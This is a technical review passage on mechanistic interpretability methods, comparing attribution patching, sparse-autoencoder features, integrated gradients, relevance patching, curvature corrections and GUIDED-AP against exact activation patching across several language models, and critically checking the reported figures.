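Heads and neurons are often hard to interpret, because a single one may respond to several unrelated things. The survey by Zhang and colleagues attributes this to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a separate small network that researchers train to recover such directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

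x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction called a *feature*, fᵢ is the feature's activation on the current token, b is a constant vector, and ε is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the size of ε and the sum of the feature activations, so nearly all the fᵢ are zero on any one token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun.

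Marks and colleagues trained 19 of these SAEs on the six-layer model Pythia-70M. Each SAE has 32,768 features, for a total of more than 600,000 per token position. Only features active on at least one of the two prompts can have an effect. Based on the average activity they report, about 1,900 features are active at each position, or roughly 11,000 in a six-word sentence. Testing that many features exactly is feasible for a few sentences in a model this small, but not for the thousands of behaviours that Marks and colleagues wanted to analyse. Larger models would need even more compute.

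The linear estimate needs little more than the usual gradient. If ∇ₓU is the gradient with respect to the whole activation vector, the estimate for feature i is

(fᵢ,corrupted − fᵢ,clean) · (∇ₓU·vᵢ)

The reconstruction error ε gets its own estimate. Leaving it out would attribute the whole behaviour to the features, although ε makes up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

Marks and colleagues checked the estimates against exact patching effects on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". The plain estimate was generally good, but it underestimated the effects in the first MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. Averaging the gradient at ten points improved those estimates considerably. They report the comparison as scatter plots without correlations, so the size of the remaining errors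 is hard to judge.

They used the path average to find circuits for four kinds of subject–verb agreement. On average, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. However, one circuit they examined closely, for sentences with a relative clause, had 86 components and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The faithfulness tests covered only the third layer onwards, because features in the earliest layers tend to respond to specific words, which may not occur in the test sentences. The plain and path-averaged estimates also differed most in the early layers, so the faithfulness results give little information about whether averaging the gradients produced better circuits.

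In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues used the ranking to change a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, and its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. They looked through the features with large estimated effects and removed those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after retraining the classifier, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. The ranking had clearly helped them find features that the classifier depended on, though this result doesn't show that each estimate was accurate.

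### Ranking features by gradient alone

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, also ranked features by gradient and then intervened on them directly. They studied a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model is about to call a statement true or false. A probe can succeed by using information that the model ignores, so they wanted to know which of the probe's features also affected the model's answer.

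They used Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 20, with prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and once by the average absolute gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would give about two.

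They then subtracted selected features from the model's activations and counted how often the answer changed. Sixteen features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and 54 such features changed 27%. Features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and random ones changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

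A high gradient rank therefore provided information beyond a high probe rank. But the ranking used the gradient without the feature's activation, so it measures sensitivity and can rank a rarely active feature near the top.

Another result suggests that activation size mattered. Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by combining their activations with their alignment to the probe, without using the model's gradient. Removing these features changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the 16 that ranked high on both lists. For this comparison, they do not report a ranking by gradient times activation, which would be the natural test of the linear estimate.

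Removing about 96 shared features changed the most answers. Removing more changed fewer, because some of the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The ranking ignored the sign of each gradient, so it mixed features that favour "True" with those that favour "False".

### Changing the backward pass

Averaging along a path takes several gradients. *Relevance patching* (RelP), introduced by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, instead takes one gradient and changes how it passes back through each layer, using rules from *layer-wise relevance propagation*. This older technique works backward from the network's output, dividing it among the components of each earlier layer, and its rules can keep the total constant from layer to layer. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

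Its rule for neurons, which replaces the slope of the activation function g with the ratio g(z)/z, amounts to a path average that needs no extra passes. For GELU, g(0) = 0, so

g(z)/z = (1/z) ∫₀ᶻ g′(s) ds

which is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 1, the slope of GELU is 1.083 and the ratio is 0.841. If an intervention moves the input from 1 to 0, the output falls by 0.841, exactly as the ratio predicts, while the slope predicts a fall of 1.083.

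The ratio is exact only for a step to zero, but activation patching moves the input to its value on another prompt. If z goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 2.155. Multiplying the step by the slope gives an estimate of 2.167, while multiplying it by the ratio gives 1.683. RelP's rules are therefore not guaranteed to improve an estimate, and the evidence for them is experimental.

RelP's estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects on the Mary and John task, while the linear estimates had almost none. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of sparse features. These were about as faithful as circuits found with integrated gradients, and finding them didn't require the extra passes.

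GIM (Edin et al., 2025) also modifies backpropagation. Its changes are meant to account for interactions between components, which an ordinary gradient at one point leaves out.

### Finding the same circuit twice

Even a faithful circuit may depend on the prompts used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this dependence for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by *bootstrap resampling*, which picks prompts at random and allows repeats, and searched for a circuit using each one. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases.

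They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 16 have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The average index was 0.56 under bootstrap resampling, 0.79 with new prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. They did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the last average covers fewer cases. On the five combinations of model and task included in all three averages, the averages were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

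Surprisingly, reusing the same prompts gave less stable circuits than writing new ones. On the Mary and John task, circuits in the base Llama model gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time under bootstrap resampling and 15% of the time with new prompts. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts in the original set, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways.

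Circuit size also affects the index. On the Mary and John task, the Llama circuits had only about seven edges in the standard setting, so replacing one edge lowers the index to 0.75. GPT-2 small had a perfect index of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but its circuit there had only one edge.

The method's settings also affected which edges it found. In GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, blending the inputs gave a circuit of 20 edges, while blending the activations gave a circuit of 5 edges. The two circuits shared one edge. The first circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 11% of prompts and the second's on 10%, so neither is clearly better by this measure.

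Some of the variation comes from the model, not the approximation. Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The linear estimates varied more, often by more than their average. If the standard deviation equals the average, using 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 10% of the average. This is enough to identify an edge with a large effect, but the order of two edges near the cut-off can easily change. More prompts would reduce this uncertainty, but would not remove errors that are in the same direction on most prompts.

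However, the circuits came from the same small part of the model and differed in which of its edges they included. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts and several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than. Only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%.

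Méloux and colleagues expect other circuit-finding methods, including RelP, to have similar problems, because these methods also average scores over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cut-off. They think GIM's variation might look different, but did not test this. They also note that Nikankin and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to choose better edges in a 2025 competition based on the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, a shared set of tests for interpretability methods.

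Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement exceeds this threshold, and its circuit for that task has only one edge.

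## Measuring curvature to find unreliable estimates

Averaging gradients along a path uses the same extra compute for every component, including those whose linear estimates were already accurate. Zhang and Wang try to find the estimates that are wrong. They compute the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, which is the largest term the linear estimate omits when the perturbation is small. They add this term to the estimate as a correction, and if it is large relative to the estimate, they take that as a sign that the estimate may be unreliable.

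### Hessian-vector products

Computing the whole Hessian H would take too long, because each row takes its own backward pass. For the residual stream at one position in GPT-2 small, H has 768 rows. But to compute the curvature term, we only need the product of H with one vector, δ. This *Hessian-vector product* takes two backward passes in total.

The first pass computes the gradient ∇U as usual. Its dot product with δ is the linear estimate, a single number that depends on the activation a. The second pass differentiates that number with respect to a. Because δ is constant, the result is

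∇(∇U·δ) = Hδ

and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ. The only special requirement is that the software keeps a record of how it computed the gradient, so that it can differentiate the gradient in turn.

For example, let U = x²y at x = 1 and y = 2, with δ = (0.1, 0.2). The gradient is (2xy, x²), and its dot product with δ is 0.2xy + 0.2x², or 0.6 at this point. Differentiating that expression with respect to x and y gives Hδ = (0.8, 0.2), so δᵀHδ is 0.12 and the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, is 0.06. Adding it raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.66, which is closer to the exact change of 0.662.

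Barak Pearlmutter published this technique in 1994. *The EM algorithm and the Laplace Approximation* (2014) restates his formula, in which Hδ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the starting point moves along δ. *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (2026) shows that the compute grows only linearly with the number of layers.

### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the linear estimate:

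score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇U·δ|)

In the example above, the score is 0.1, and the actual error is 10.3% of the estimate. A score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it.

The score ignores the higher-order terms. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path, those terms are at most L‖δ‖³/6. Let α be this bound divided by the size of the curvature term. Zhang and Wang prove that the true error, as a fraction of the estimate, differs from the score by at most α times the score. With α = 0.2 and a score of 0.5, the error is between 40% and 60% of the estimate. Researchers don't know L in advance, so they can't calculate this range for a new component.

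Dividing by the linear estimate inflates the score when the estimate is close to zero. Suppose two components each have an estimate of 0.0001, with curvature terms of 0.001 and 0.5. Their scores are 10 and 5,000, so any reasonable threshold flags both, although the first hardly matters and the second may be among the most important in the model. Zhang and Wang recommend using the absolute error bounds in such cases, but those bounds again require L. Sorting by the curvature term would separate the two components.

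Sorting would not help if the curvature were also zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on one prompt and 5 on the other, its output rises from 0 to 5, but its slope and curvature at −1 are both zero. Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity whenever the linear estimate is exactly zero, which flags this neuron along with every neuron that stays inactive on both prompts, but the correction is zero for all of them.

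### Curvature at the component and in the network

It would be simpler to use only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which a short formula gives. Let z be the neuron's input, f its activation function and G the rest of the network, so that U = G(f(z)). Differentiating twice gives

∂²U/∂z² = G′·f″(z) + G″·f′(z)²

where f″ is the local curvature. Zhang and Wang compared it with the full curvature on the left in three model families. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66, with a correlation of 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½ f″(z)δ² produced errors of more than 750%.

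The local curvature predicts the error poorly because it doesn't measure how the neuron's output affects the rest of the network. For example, if the inputs to two GELU neurons both rise from 0 to 0.5, the local formula gives a correction of 0.1 for each. But if the utility rises by 0.01 per unit of one neuron's output and falls by 2 per unit of the other's, the bend in the activation function changes the utility by 0.001 in the first case and by −0.2 in the second. Curvature in later layers, the term with G″, also contributes to the error.

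Zhang and Wang conclude from this that most of the error arises downstream of the component. That is right for the outputs of attention heads, but the comparison doesn't show it for neurons, because the local formula also omits G′, which an ordinary backward pass provides. A fair local correction would be ½ G′f″(z)δ², which they don't report testing.

When a neuron is patched before its activation function, most of the error in the linear estimate seems to come from that function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches before the function and 6.2% for patches after it, even though the exact effect and the downstream network are the same in both cases. Adding the full curvature term reduced the first error to 15.6% but barely changed the second, which fell to 6.1%.

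### Correcting in several steps

In the sigmoid example, where z moves from 6 to 0, the score of about 3 correctly flags the linear estimate as unreliable, but the corrected value of −0.059 is still far from the exact effect of −0.4975. The slope and curvature at z = 6 give little indication of how steep the curve becomes near z = 0.

Zhang and Wang therefore divide the path into K equal steps, compute the slope and the curvature at the start of each step, and add up the K corrected estimates. Each step has length ‖δ‖/K, so its higher-order terms are at most L‖δ‖³/(6K³). There are K steps, which gives

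|error| ≤ L‖δ‖³ / (6K²)

provided that the smoothness condition holds from the start of every step. Doubling the number of steps reduces the bound to a quarter. The table shows the results for the sigmoid.

| Steps K | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.059 | 0.439 |
| 2 | −0.338 | 0.160 |
| 3 | −0.449 | 0.048 |
| 5 | −0.488 | 0.009 |
| 10 | −0.497 | 0.001 |

Correcting for curvature in a single step can also make an estimate worse. If z moves from 2 to −4, the exact effect is −0.863 and the linear estimate is −0.630. The curvature term is −1.439, so the corrected estimate is −2.069, more than twice the true size. Correcting in five steps gives −0.884. The score is 2.3 for this path and 3.0 for the path from 6 to 0, so it flags both estimates. But it cannot be used to predict that a single step will slightly improve the estimate for the path from 6 to 0 and worsen the estimate for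 this one.

Each step takes two backward passes, so five steps take as many as integrated gradients with ten points. If integrated gradients uses gradients at the midpoints of m equal steps, the same smoothness condition limits its error to L‖δ‖³/(24m²). For ten midpoints, this bound is one sixteenth of the bound for five corrected steps. Measuring the curvature therefore has no clear theoretical advantage over using more gradients. In the sigmoid example, five midpoint gradients already gave −0.498.

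### Results for attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested seven models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used the Mary and John task, the Greater-Than task and a set of factual statements for the model to complete. To corrupt the prompt, they swapped a name in the Mary and John task and replaced one early token with a random one in the other two tasks. The utility was the log-probability of the correct next token.

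They measured the exact effect of patching every head, took the five heads with the largest effects, and averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for those five. The table gives this average as a percentage of the range of the exact effects. Integrated gradients was applied to one head at a time, using ten points.

| Task and model | Linear estimate | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
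|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Mary and John, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Greater-Than, Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
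| Greater-Than, Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Factual, Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Factual, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Factual, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

Five steps improved on the linear estimate in every case Zhang and Wang tried. On the Mary and John task, five steps removed most of the error in four of the five models. The exception was Pythia-410M, as Zhang and Wang had predicted. A single step more than doubled its error, as in the sigmoid example that overshoots, and five steps reduced the error to only slightly below its original level.

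The best single result, 0.62% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, is doubtful. The task needs two-digit numbers that are single tokens, but Gemma splits such numbers in two, so Zhang and Wang leave the other methods' entries in this row blank. They do not explain why the same problem didn't rule out the one-step result.

The figures for five steps on Greater-Than are also uncertain. For GPT-2 small, the two methods' errors of 23.33% and 32.98% differ by almost ten percentage points, but the paper's paired comparison lists a difference of 0.16 and marks the methods as tied. For Pythia-410M, it lists a difference of 0.08, while the errors in the table differ by about three percentage points. If the paired differences are right, the five-step correction did no better than integrated gradients on this task.

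### Errors that more steps don't remove

On the factual prompts, integrated gradients left errors of 32% to 64%. This is surprising because, for one head at a time, the method should converge to the exact effect as the number of points grows. Zhang and Wang also note that it should converge in theory, but they don't explain the large errors.

Sampling the path at too few points probably doesn't explain these errors. Five corrected steps and ten plain gradients sample the path differently, so their errors should differ if either method sampled it too coarsely. But the errors are within half a percentage point of each other on all three factual tasks where both methods have results. Both methods seem to have nearly converged to a value other than the measured effect.

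Pythia-410M shows the same pattern on the Mary and John task. If the whole error of 47.48% came from higher-order terms and fell as 1/K² with K steps, five steps would reduce it to about 2%. It fell only to 18.03% and stopped improving after about ten steps. Integrated gradients gave an error of 17.26% with ten points and 18.47% with 35.

One possible cause is that the experiments measured exact effects in one direction and took gradients in the other. The paper's introduction describes patching clean activations into the corrupted run, while its list of symbols defines a as the clean activation. With such a mismatch, the rest of the network would be in a different state for the two measurements, and adding steps would not make the estimates match the exact effects. A difference in the patched positions or in numerical precision could have a similar effect. Until someone finds the cause,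 the factual results are weak evidence about how well any of these methods handles curvature.

### Typical heads and important heads

Zhang and Wang write that one step reduces the error for the top five heads by 72% to 90%, but in their table only the doubtful Gemma result reaches that range. The next largest reduction is 62%, and the reduction for factual prompts in Pythia-410M is 4%.

The range matches a different measurement in the appendix, the median reduction in relative error over all heads. This was 72.0% in Pythia-410M, 74.5% in GPT-2 small, 90.0% in Gemma-2-2B and 90.4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The typical head has a small effect, and its estimate is already good. In Pythia-410M, one step reduced the median error on factual prompts from 4.1% to 1.1%, but the error for the five most important heads stayed above 65%.

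Higher-order terms probably explain part of this gap, because heads with large effects tend to have large perturbations, and those terms grow with the cube of the perturbation's size. The rest would come from whatever makes integrated gradients differ from the exact effects. The correction is most reliable for heads that a researcher would have ranked low without it.

GIM, which changes the backward pass to account for interactions, also reduces the median error but tends to increase the error for the most important heads. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, compared with 1.0% for one curvature step. For the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than the linear estimate on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.71%, three times that of the linear estimate.

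This may be due to the test as much as the method. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, but they score it here on the effects of single heads. As with the AND gate, a component's share of a joint effect can differ greatly from the effect of changing it alone.

They also claim that five curvature steps beat integrated gradients in Pythia-410M with 3.5 times less compute. This claim compares the 18.03% error of five curvature steps with the 18.47% error of integrated gradients at 35 points. But integrated gradients had a lower error, 17.26%, with ten points, which take the same number of backward passes as five curvature steps. The two methods tied on most other tasks.

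### Which estimates the score flags

To test how well the score identifies unreliable estimates, Zhang and Wang defined these as estimates off by more than 50%. Among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%. The flagged group contained 89% of the unreliable estimates (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were unreliable (the precision). These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were unreliable, so flagging at random would have had a precision of about 16%.

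Someone who verifies the flagged components exactly can tolerate low precision. The score would cut the number of components to test by 60% but would miss about one in nine unreliable estimates.

The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, which is lower than the results at the 0.3 threshold would suggest. Splitting the estimates into flagged and unflagged at that threshold would give an area of 0.79, and using the full range of scores should normally do at least as well. Either the highest scores were often false alarms, or the figures come from different data.

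Zhang and Wang also divided components into quarters, once by the size of the perturbation and once by the size of the exact effect. In every model, the area exceeded 0.97 in the upper three quarters. They don't explain how this fits with an overall area of 0.70, but the lowest quarter could account for it. If that quarter contained 57% of the unreliable estimates and the score was no better than chance for them, the overall area would be 0.70 even if it was 0.97 for the rest.

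This would be reassuring, because missing errors on components with tiny effects does little harm. But a linear estimate should be most accurate for the smallest perturbations, so large errors there would need another cause. Rounding could be the cause, since the experiments ran partly in reduced numerical precision and a tiny exact effect is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

The share of flagged components also varies without explanation. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10.1%. The 40% figure includes neurons patched before their activation function, whose estimates are much worse than those for heads. The 7% figure may cover only heads.

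On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 91% of the gain from correcting everything, with 26% of the compute. That saving is hard to believe for a single-step correction, because the score already contains δᵀHδ, and adding half of it to the estimate takes almost no extra compute. Selecting components saves compute only if the selected ones then get a correction that needs more of it, such as several steps or an exact patch.

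### Head 11 in layer 4

The correction helped most clearly with head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which Zhang and Wang describe as a detector of repeated tokens. Averaged over 50 Mary and John prompts, the exact effect of patching this head was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The linear estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The head's curvature score was 1.32, so a threshold of 0.3 would have flagged its linear estimate as unreliable.

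The correction recovered only 39% of the missing effect, but this was enough to change which heads end up in a circuit.

| Heads kept | Share of the true top heads, linear estimate | Share after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

In the last three rows, the linear ranking missed exactly one head, which must have been this one because it was in 27th place. In the first row, the improvement came from another head, because 12th place is still outside the top ten.

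The correction hardly changed the overall order of the heads. On this task, Kendall's rank correlation with the exact order was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. Zhang and Wang argue that the gains come near the cut-off that determines what a circuit search keeps. They also think the linear estimate tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large clean activations, because swapping the name changes those activations a lot.

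A researcher verifying the linear ranking from the top would have reached this head after 27 forward passes per prompt, or after 12 with the corrected ranking.

### Circuits and sparse features

More accurate scores for single edges usually gave more faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang ranked edges by the five-step estimate and tested the resulting circuits on six combinations of model and task from the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*. One of the benchmark's measures is how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's across different circuit sizes, so lower is better. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 0.086 with edge attribution patching and 0.027 with the five-step estimate. It also fell on four of the other five combinations, but rose from 0.045 to 0.054 on the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-2B. The results are encouraging because they don't depend on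 agreement with single-edge patches.

The linear estimates for sparse features needed much less correction. In the residual stream before layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, the estimates for about 2,500 features per layer already had correlations of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. One curvature step reduced their average error by 81.5% for layer 5 and 85.5% for layer 9. A single feature is a small part of the stream, so removing or changing it is a small perturbation. Both layers also come after the early part of the network, where Marks and colleagues had found that the linear estimates were too low.

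### What the correction costs

One backward pass gives the linear estimate for every component. The same is not true of curvature. If the second backward pass uses the perturbations of all components together, the result for component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

and only the first term is the component's own curvature. The others come from its interactions with the rest.

For example, in the AND gate AB under noising, A has no curvature of its own, so its linear estimate of −1 is exact. A shared pass adds ½ to this estimate, and the resulting −½ is A's share of the joint effect, not the effect of A alone.

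Zhang and Wang report that correcting all components in Pythia-410M took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the linear estimates. A time of 2.2 seconds is possible only if the components share passes. Elsewhere, Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per component for one step and ten for five steps, which is correct if each component is corrected separately.

Random signs make it possible to isolate each component's curvature while sharing passes across components. Zhang and colleagues, whose GUIDED-AP method corrects estimates using a few exact measurements, also describe a variant that multiplies each perturbation by +1 or −1 at random before computing the product. A component's own curvature term is the same for either sign, while each interaction term is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the interactions average out over many draws. For the AND gate,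 equal signs give +1 and opposite signs give −1, so the average is zero, which matches each input's own curvature. With few draws, the interactions make the estimate noisy, and even with many, the average omits terms of higher order than curvature.

Correcting each head's estimate separately is accurate, but it takes more compute than measuring the head's exact effect with a single forward pass. Even one curvature step requires a backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Five steps take roughly as much as 25 forward passes and still leave some error.

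The same applies to larger models. Zhang and Wang left out integrated gradients for the models with 8 billion or more parameters because ten points per head would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, while an exact patch needs only a forward pass, so exact patches for the same heads would take about a thirtieth of that time, or 20 GPU-hours. One-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. They had to patch all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B exactly anyway to measure the errors.

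## Correcting estimates with a few exact interventions

Patching a component takes less compute than correcting its linear estimate for curvature, and it also shows the estimate's error. GUIDED-AP uses the errors of a few patched components to correct the estimates for all the others, which can work only if the errors are similar across components. Zhang and Wang, two of the method's three authors, also ran the curvature experiments, so the two studies aren't independent.

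### One shift for every unmeasured component

Suppose a researcher can afford B exact patches on a prompt. The obvious plan is to verify the B largest estimates and leave the rest alone. GUIDED-AP spends part of the budget differently:

1. Compute the linear estimates for all components and rank them by absolute size.
2. Divide the ranked list into equal groups and patch a few randomly chosen components from each. For this *pilot* sample, subtract the linear estimates from the exact effects to get the errors.
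3. Add the median of these errors to the estimate of every component that remains unpatched.
4. Use the rest of the budget to verify the largest estimates outside the pilot.

Zhang and colleagues used 256 patches per layer, including 64 for a pilot that covered eight components from each of eight groups. The example here uses eight invented components in two groups, A to D and E to H, with a budget of four patches, two of them for the pilot. The pilot patches happen to fall on D and F.

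| Component | Linear estimate | Exact effect | Error | GUIDED-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.50 (verified) |
| B | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 (verified) |
| C | 0.12 | 0.16 | +0.04 | 0.15 |
| D | −0.09 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.06 (pilot) |
| E | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.02 | 0.09 |
| F | 0.04 | 0.07 | +0.03 | 0.07 (pilot) |
| G | −0.02 | 0.02 | +0.04 | 0.01 |
| H | 0.01 | 0.03 | +0.02 | 0.04 |

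The median pilot error is 0.03, so we add 0.03 to the estimates for C, E, G and H, which brings each within 0.01 of the exact effect. Their total error is then 0.04, compared with 0.11 if we had verified A to D and left E to H uncorrected.

The shift removes 0.08 of the error in the four unpatched components. But the pilot patched F instead of C, whose error is slightly larger, and this adds back 0.01. The net gain is 0.07. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gain always breaks down this way, with a further loss if the pilot median differs from the best possible shift.

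That further loss can be large. If the pilot had picked B and E, the median would have been −0.04, the shift would have moved every remaining estimate in the wrong direction, and the total error would have been 0.28. A pilot of 64 is rarely this unrepresentative. By the paper's bound, its median lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors with probability at least 98.8%.

The pilot also has to include ordinary components. Verifying only the largest estimates and using their median error as the shift would save patches, but it can make the other estimates less accurate. In the example, that median is −0.035, and applying it to components E through H would raise the total error from 0.11 to 0.25. When Zhang and colleagues tried this method, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task and nearly doubled in two. Drawing the pilot evenly from ranked groups mattered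 less, since a purely random pilot did about as well on Gemma-2-9B.

They chose the median because it minimises the sum of absolute errors and is barely affected by a few extreme values. For subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B, shifting the estimates by the median of the pilot errors reduced the error by 19%, while shifting them by the mean reduced it by 10%.

### Results on single prompts

The experiments covered the MLP neurons in three layers of each model, with 14,336 to 25,600 neurons per layer. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error compared with using the same runtime for verification alone.

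| Model | Mary and John | Factual statements | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The Gemma results are the most reliable because each task had 100 prompts, and at least 96 of them showed an improvement. The Qwen3-32B result on the Mary and John task comes from only ten prompts.

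The error was already small before correction. On 30 of the Mary and John prompts, the linear estimates for Gemma-2-9B had a total error equal to 1.47% of the total size of the effects. Verification alone reduced this to 1.29%, and GUIDED-AP reduced it to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. This is expected because adding one small number to thousands of estimates rarely changes which components have the largest effects. The correction is useful for measuring many small effects, but it does little to help find the main parts of a circuit.

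The shift is small enough for rounding to matter. Every exact effect subtracts the same score from the unpatched run, so a rounding error in that score changes all of them by the same amount, just as a real shared error would. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the logits for the reference effects in higher precision and compared the resulting effects with the original corrected estimates. The reductions fell to between 4% and 23%. When they also used the more precise logits for the pilot and the verified components, the reductions rose back to between 10% and 25%, so rounding in the logits doesn't explain most of the gain.

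Whether the method saves time depends on the required accuracy. For a total error of at most 1% on the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while verification alone took 16.4 seconds and 2,416 patches. On subject–verb agreement, verification reached the same target after 32 patches and was about three times faster than GUIDED-AP. On the factual task, GUIDED-AP did not reach the target. For a total error of at most 2%, the uncorrected linear estimates were enough on all three tasks.

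Zhang and colleagues also compared GUIDED-AP with the curvature correction. On the Mary and John task, correcting 256 neurons with five curvature steps took 169 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.31%. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. Most of the 1.31% error was in the thousands of neurons left uncorrected, so it is a poor measure of the curvature correction's accuracy.

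### Size for verifying, sign for correcting

Suppose two heads have the following errors on four prompts.

| Head | Errors | Best constant correction | Average absolute error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.20, −0.20, +0.20, −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Q | +0.05, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

Adding a constant works only when the errors have a consistent sign, so it removes the error for Q but doesn't help P. P's errors are still predictably large, so P is the head to verify on a new prompt. The choice of what to verify depends on how large the error is expected to be after correction.

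For an average effect over many prompts, however, P's errors cancel and its average is already right, while Q's average is 0.05 too low. A correction improves an average only if it moves it toward the exact value by less than twice the error. Adding 0.09 to Q's average would reduce the error to 0.04, but adding 0.11 would increase it to 0.06.

A single prompt gives a researcher at most one exact measurement per component, which isn't enough to show how large the error in that component's estimate usually is. GUIDED-AP therefore verifies the largest estimates, on the assumption that large estimates tend to have large errors. If measurements from earlier prompts are available, GUIDED-AP can use them to determine each component's typical error.

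### Learning from earlier prompts

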